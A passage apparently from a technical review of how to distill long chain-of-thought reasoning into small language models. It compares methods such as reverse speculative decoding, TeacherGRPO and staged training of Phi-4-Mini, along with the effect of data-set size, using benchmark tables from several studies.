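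The size of the lead is less certain, because much of it comes from one benchmark, Minerva. The student trained on randomly chosen solutions scored 19.2 on Minerva, while the students trained on each of the pool's five teachers alone scored between 22.2 and 27.2. A random mixture could be worse than each of its parts, but the runs may also have been graded differently. Without Minerva, SeqLSS leads perplexity by 1.0 point and random choice by 2.4.

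### Replacing unlikely tokens

Instead of choosing among finished solutions, a developer can steer a solution towards the student while the teacher is writing it. Kim, Seo and Lee (2025), in *In Their Own Words*, call their method reverse speculative decoding. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them, which saves time. Here the roles are the other way round:

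1. The teacher proposes the next token.
2. If the student gives that token a probability of at least 1%, the token stays.
3. If not, the student supplies a token of its own.
4. Both models continue from the resulting text.

The student can rate the teacher's proposals only if the two models divide text into tokens in nearly the same way. The main experiment used a 7B teacher, Qwen3-0.6B as the student, and the 1,000 problems from *s1*. Qwen3-0.6B is newer than the Qwen2.5 students and, unlike them, reasons at length before any distillation. For comparison, another copy of the student trained on s1K-1.1, which contains DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same problems.

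The teacher could solve only 234 of the problems by itself, and the joint procedure solved 180 of those within 16 attempts each. For the other problems, the student trained on the first 128 tokens of a failed attempt. The student's replacements made up 0.64% of tokens, or about 27 in an average solution of 4,266 tokens.

Kim, Seo and Lee did test the untrained student. The table's mathematics column is the plain average of AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test on which guessing scores 25%.

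| Training solutions | Average of all four | Mathematics | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.0 | 26.4 | 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1's (s1K-1.1) | 20.6 | 23.2 | 12.9 |
| The 7B teacher's | 20.3 | 23.0 | 12.3 |
| The student's own correct ones | 25.8 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| Student proposes, teacher checks | 20.9 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Reverse speculative decoding | 27.2 | 27.4 | 26.8 |

Both sets of unedited teacher solutions did clear harm. The 7B teacher's solutions were no easier to learn from than those of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so using a smaller teacher does not automatically make learning easier.

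Reverse speculative decoding avoided the harm and finished 1.3 points above the untrained student. In mathematics, though, it beat training on the student's own correct solutions by only 0.3 points. Most of its remaining advantage is on GPQA-Diamond, where the untrained student scored about as well as guessing. The student also saw far less long reasoning, with 180 complete solutions compared to 1,000 for the student trained on s1K-1.1, so part of the benefit may come from training less, as with mix distillation.

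The student's score depends on the choice of a 1% threshold. Loosening it to 0.3% left the student at 24.5, below where it started, and tightening it to 3% or 10% gave about 26.4. In the s1K-1.1 solutions, 6.7% of tokens fell below the 1% threshold, and many of these were connecting words that turn the reasoning in a new direction.

The edited solutions suited only the student that had helped to write them. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 39.3 to 41.8 on solutions made with its own help, but fell to 34.8 on those made for the 0.6B model. Llama 3.2 1B barely improved even on its own set, from 8.5 to 8.6. Llama naturally writes briefly, and its solutions averaged only 1,081 tokens. Repeating the procedure three times, with the newly trained student taking part in each round, brought Qwen3-0.6B down to 23.7.

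The row in which the student proposes and the teacher checks shows a step towards on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own attempts during training and the teacher grades them token by token. This gives the student feedback on its own mistakes. In this experiment, the student trained on a fixed set of jointly written solutions, so it lost some of that benefit. Its mathematics score stayed at the untrained level, and its GPQA-Diamond score fell sharply because it often ran out of tokens before answering.

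### Retraining the teacher

The last approach changes the teacher before it writes any solutions. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, first trained a 3B Qwen teacher to imitate its 0.5B student's token probabilities. On date puzzles, the student's accuracy after distillation rose from 30.2% to 38.5% when the teacher had trained for 40 steps. But by step 80, the teacher had picked up so many of the student's errors that its own accuracy had dropped from 59.2% to 43.8%, and the student's had fallen to 29.0%.

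Their solution is to train the teacher with reinforcement learning. The teacher writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. An answer gets a higher reward if it is correct and if its tokens are close to what the student would write. The reward for closeness starts with the tokens on which the two models disagree most and gradually takes in the rest. A penalty discourages length but mostly exempts the steps where the models are uncertain, since those are likely to be the important ones.

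Lei and colleagues tested this with the Qwen pair and with a 1B Gemma 3 teacher paired with a 270M student. The table shows results for students trained on the teacher's written answers. The first two columns give average scores across four sets of mostly multiple-choice questions about dates, science and common sense.

| Teacher | Qwen 0.5B, four sets | Gemma 270M, four sets | Qwen 0.5B, MATH | Gemma 270M, MATH |
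|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 33.1 | 17.2 | 20.9 | 3.7 |
| Original | 37.4 | 23.0 | 25.6 | 3.5 |
| Trained to imitate the student | 39.3 | 23.8 | 30.0 | 3.8 |
| TeacherGRPO | 41.1 | 25.6 | 28.1 | 4.1 |

On the four question sets, even the original teachers improved their students, and TeacherGRPO added 3.7 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Gemma. The gains were larger when the students learned from the teacher's full token probabilities instead of its text, and Qwen rose from 39.2 to 45.5.

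The 0.5B student scored 39.7 on the science questions and 47.4 on one of the common-sense sets when trained with a speculative method, in which teacher and student take turns during training. It scored 40.7 and 47.3 with ordinary training on the teacher's probabilities, so the speculative method had no clear advantage on these two sets.

On MATH, the simpler imitation method did better for Qwen, and none of the methods changed the Gemma student's score by as much as half a point. The teachers were also small instruct models. The experiment shows that training can make a 3B teacher easier for a 0.5B student to follow, but it doesn't test whether the same training would make a strong reasoning model's long solutions less harmful.

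## How many examples a small model needs

The remedies so far change the solutions a student trains on, and a developer can also change the number of solutions. *s1* and *LIMO* suggested that about a thousand would be enough, but both used 32B students.

### A thousand examples at 3.8B

In April 2025, Xu, Peng and colleagues at Microsoft fine-tuned a much smaller model, the 3.8B Phi-4-Mini, on LIMO's examples and, separately, on s1K, the 1,000 examples from *s1* (*Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, 2025). They allowed about 32,000 tokens per answer and averaged scores over three runs. The table also gives the scores that *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported for a 32B student trained on 817 examples.

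| Student and training data | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Mini, untrained | 71.8 | 36.9 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Mini, LIMO | 57.8 | 24.8 | 6.7 |
| Phi-4-Mini, s1K | 47.0 | 26.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, untrained | 79.4 | 48.0 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, LIMO | 94.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

On MATH-500, training on LIMO's data raised the 32B student's score by 15 points but lowered Phi-4-Mini's by 14, and training on s1K lowered Phi-4-Mini's by 25. The standard error of such a difference is about three points, so chance is very unlikely to explain either loss. On GPQA, Phi-4-Mini fell from 12 points above guessing to roughly guessing level. The AIME losses are weak evidence by themselves, since the three scores amount to about nine, six and three correct answers out of 90.

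Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the limited capacity of small models. Their test doesn't isolate the effect of size, because they didn't train a larger Phi model on the same data. They don't give the training settings for these two runs. Too many updates seems a less likely cause here than in experiments with thousands of examples, since even five passes through 817 examples in batches of eight would take only about 500 updates.

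LIMO's examples may have been especially unsuitable for a small student. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that a 7B mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and kept those that even strong reasoning models often failed. They also favoured solutions that frequently check their own steps. These choices suited a 32B student, which learned more from harder problems and more thorough solutions in their tests. But a 3.8B general-purpose model probably could not have solved most of these problems by itself, and frequent checking is the part of long reasoning that small students tend to copy badly.

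### Size or knowledge

Ye and colleagues argue that a few examples are enough only if the model has already learned the knowledge it needs in pretraining. The examples then show the model how to use that knowledge at length. To test this, they trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with weaker mathematical pretraining, on the same examples. It reached 10.0 on AIME 2024 and 60.4 on MATH-500, far below the newer model's 57.1 and 94.8.

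So 32 billion parameters alone are not enough. But the comparison leaves out the older model's scores before it was trained on the examples, so the examples may have helped it a little or harmed it.

Training on a large data set can also make a 32B student worse. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from the NuminaMath collection, and the model's MATH-500 score fell from 79.4 to 59.2.

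*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports the results of training Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes on only 29 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. This was enough to bring out substantial reasoning performance in the 32B model, but the 1.5B and 7B models gained little or got worse. The smaller models still improved at predicting the text of solutions they had not trained on, so better prediction of long reasoning evidently does not guarantee solving more problems.

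The 32B student also improved substantially with a LoRA add-on that had only 0.03% as many trainable parameters. Its advantage therefore didn't come only from having more parameters to adjust, which fits the idea that the examples draw on abilities the larger model already has.

### 920 examples on a base model

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, report notable gains from fewer than 920 examples and discuss them as evidence about smaller models. But the experiment appears to be the same one they described in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), where the student was still quite large, the 32B base model of the Qwen2.5 family. The 2025 paper left students below 32B to future work.

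The training problems were all 920 AIME questions from 1983 to 2023. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one solution to each, and Hu and colleagues kept them all, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers. After five passes through this data, the student's score rose from 16.8 to 61.2 on AIME 2024 and from 70.1 to 93.8 on MATH-500.

A base model may react differently from an instruct model because it has no carefully tuned way of answering that training could disturb. It also has more to gain from learning to answer questions at all. The untrained model scored 70.1 on MATH-500 when Hu and colleagues gave it the bare question, but only 41.7 with the prompt template they used in training. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from learning the format, but that can hardly explain a rise from 1.9 to 34.6 on HMMT, a difficult high-school competition.

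Starting from a base model is unlikely to help a small student, because Li and colleagues found a larger long CoT gap in small base models than in instruct models.

The 32B student also seems to have learned more than a style. When Hu and colleagues blocked it from writing words such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", its AIME 2024 score fell to 50.3, still three times the untrained score, and its MATH-500 score fell by only 2.1 points. In one answer, the student reconsidered its steps in Chinese instead. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' students with 1B parameters or fewer became more accurate when an edit to their weights removed the long style.

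### From 8,000 to 220,000 examples

Luo and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on the amount of data. They trained their nine instruct models on sets of 8,000 to 220,000 long solutions and averaged each model's accuracy over AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

Qwen 14B scored 50% untrained, fell to 45% after 8,000 examples, was well above 50% by 16,000, and reached 66% at 32,000. Qwen 1.5B needed about 32,000 examples to get slightly above its untrained score.

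After 220,000 examples, the smallest students still scored lower than they had before training. Qwen 0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma 3 1B scored 15%, down from 24%. Gemma had lost about three quarters of its accuracy after 8,000 examples, so the additional data helped it regain some of that loss.

The dip therefore also affects models well above 3B, and smaller students generally needed more data to recover. These results cannot show whether the smallest students would recover with millions of examples or had reached a limit.

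Oddly, 8,000 examples hurt a 14B student, while 920 helped a 32B one. Size may be the reason, but the training also differed. On the smallest set, Luo and colleagues' students received about 4,000 updates, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Hu and colleagues' student received 295 updates at a peak rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Fewer or smaller updates might shrink or eliminate the 14B student's dip, although Luo and colleagues did choose their settings after a preliminary search.

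In Luo and colleagues' experiment, larger datasets also meant more training. Counting repeats, students processed 32,000 solutions with the smallest set and 440,000 with the largest, almost 14 times as many. The recovery could therefore come from new problems, larger batches, or the additional training.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes through a small set of long solutions with fewer passes through a large one, keeping the number of updates fixed. The small set produced much better students across all the models and data sources tested, which gives some reason to think that new problems matter less than they seem to. The paper suggests using the student's accuracy at predicting its training tokens to decide when to stop training, but it found no general rule for how large the set should be.

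They also have no good explanation for why memorising a small set should improve reasoning on new problems. The result fits poorly with the idea that too many updates damage an instruct model. If the result holds for students of 3B and below, a 1.5B student might recover by training on the same 8,000 examples many more times. Luo and colleagues did not test this, because their experiment used at most four passes.

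### What much larger data sets achieve

Students below 4B parameters can learn long reasoning very well from enough data. DeepSeek trained a 1.5B Qwen model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, and it scored 83.9 on MATH-500, according to Xu and colleagues. But the Qwen model was already specialised in mathematics, so a general-purpose 1.5B model might not do as well with the same number of examples.

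Xu and colleagues did start from a general-purpose model. After the failure with LIMO and s1K, they trained Phi-4-Mini in four stages:

1. **Mid-training.** They collected about 10 million solutions to 1.6 million problems, mostly mathematical, and trained the model on the correct ones. Each training sequence could hold several solutions.
2. **Fine-tuning.** The model trained on a smaller selection of harder problems, with one solution per sequence, so that it would learn where to stop.
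3. **Preference training.** The model trained on pairs of answers to the same problem, one correct and one wrong.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote its own answers and received a reward of +1 for a correct one and −1 for a wrong one.

Preference training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β log [p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)] − β log [p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the correct answer and y⁻ is the wrong one. The current model gives an answer probability p, and the model from before this stage gives it p₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the earlier model. The loss falls when the correct answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one, so this stage uses wrong solutions that ordinary distillation discards.

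| After stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Mid-training | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| Preference training | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

The two distillation stages, which used millions of examples, account for 17.5 of the 22.8 points gained on MATH-500. The same kind of training did a lot of damage when it used only a thousand examples. The final model also beat DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen, which scored 91.4 in Xu and colleagues' tests.

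The 10 million solutions are not a minimum. Xu and colleagues kept adding data until the model stopped improving on a validation set, and they report no scores for training sets between a thousand examples and the full collection. Phi-4-Mini might have beaten its score from before this training with a small fraction of the data, as Luo and colleagues' 1.5B student did.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

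Many developers use distillation as preparation for reinforcement learning, so a temporary loss might not matter if the later training repairs it. Luo and colleagues tested this with Qwen students of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B. They compared three starting points for each size: no distillation, distillation on 8,000 long examples, and distillation on 128,000. During reinforcement learning, the students wrote eight answers to each of about 8,000 MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

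Students that started from 8,000 examples had lower accuracy and longer answers throughout reinforcement learning than students that skipped distillation. Students that started from 128,000 examples improved faster than the others and finished with the highest accuracy at all three sizes.

The 0.5B student is the most surprising case. Distillation on 128,000 examples had left it below its untrained baseline, but reinforcement learning then raised its score by more than 60%, to 13% above that baseline. These gains appear to be relative, so a 60% gain from an accuracy of about 11% would be roughly seven percentage points.

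A student's score straight after distillation can be a poor guide to what it has learned. Early in reinforcement learning, the distilled students' answers became much shorter and their accuracy rose. Some students may already have had useful skills that their scores missed because their answers were too long to finish. The limit of 8,192 tokens probably helped shorten the answers, since an answer cut off before reaching a result received no reward.

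Reinforcement learning has its own difficulties with small models. Xu and colleagues used GRPO, which, as in TeacherGRPO, favours answers with above-average rewards. It gives each answer an advantage based on its reward R:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. On hard problems, Phi-4-Mini sometimes needed a group of 128 answers to get one right. Correct answers to a single problem could also range from 12,000 to 20,000 tokens, which made training unstable. Xu and colleagues therefore chose problems with answers of similar length and balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers.

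Small data sets may suit small models better in reinforcement learning than in distillation, because the student learns from answers in its own style. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes LIMR, a method that selects the most useful practice problems. Training on 1,389 selected problems worked at least as well as training on all 8,523. According to the survey, the smallest fine-tuning sets work best for larger models, while LIMR improved the smaller models in the study. LIMR may not suit the very smallest models, since Luo and colleagues' students of 0.5B to 3B parameters gained only a little from reinforcement learning without distillation.

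### Newer small students

Several studies from 2026 used newer students, which generally start from stronger pretraining. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a distilled 4B model that outperformed several larger models, including some 32B ones, on mathematics, science and programming. *OmniThoughtVis* (2026) covers Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text. Distillation raised the 2B student from 34.1 to 43.0 on MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, and the 4B student by 16.8 points.

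*ReEfBench* (2026) is less encouraging about what such students learn. It used a 32B teacher and Qwen3 students of 4B, 8B and 14B. The 4B and 8B students reflected on their work more often than larger models did, but the quality of reflection fell as models got smaller. The paper suggests that students below 14B mainly copy the form of long reasoning. Yan and colleagues' 4B model shows that this cannot be a general limit on accuracy, though a model can get more answers right without reflecting well.

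There is less evidence on small data sets. Training on s1K-1.1 made Qwen3-0.6B worse, so newer pretraining did not prevent this in a student of that size. Small students can still learn narrower skills from very little data. Models as small as 0.5B improved on many BIG-Bench Hard puzzles after at most 150 examples per task, though with much shorter solutions.
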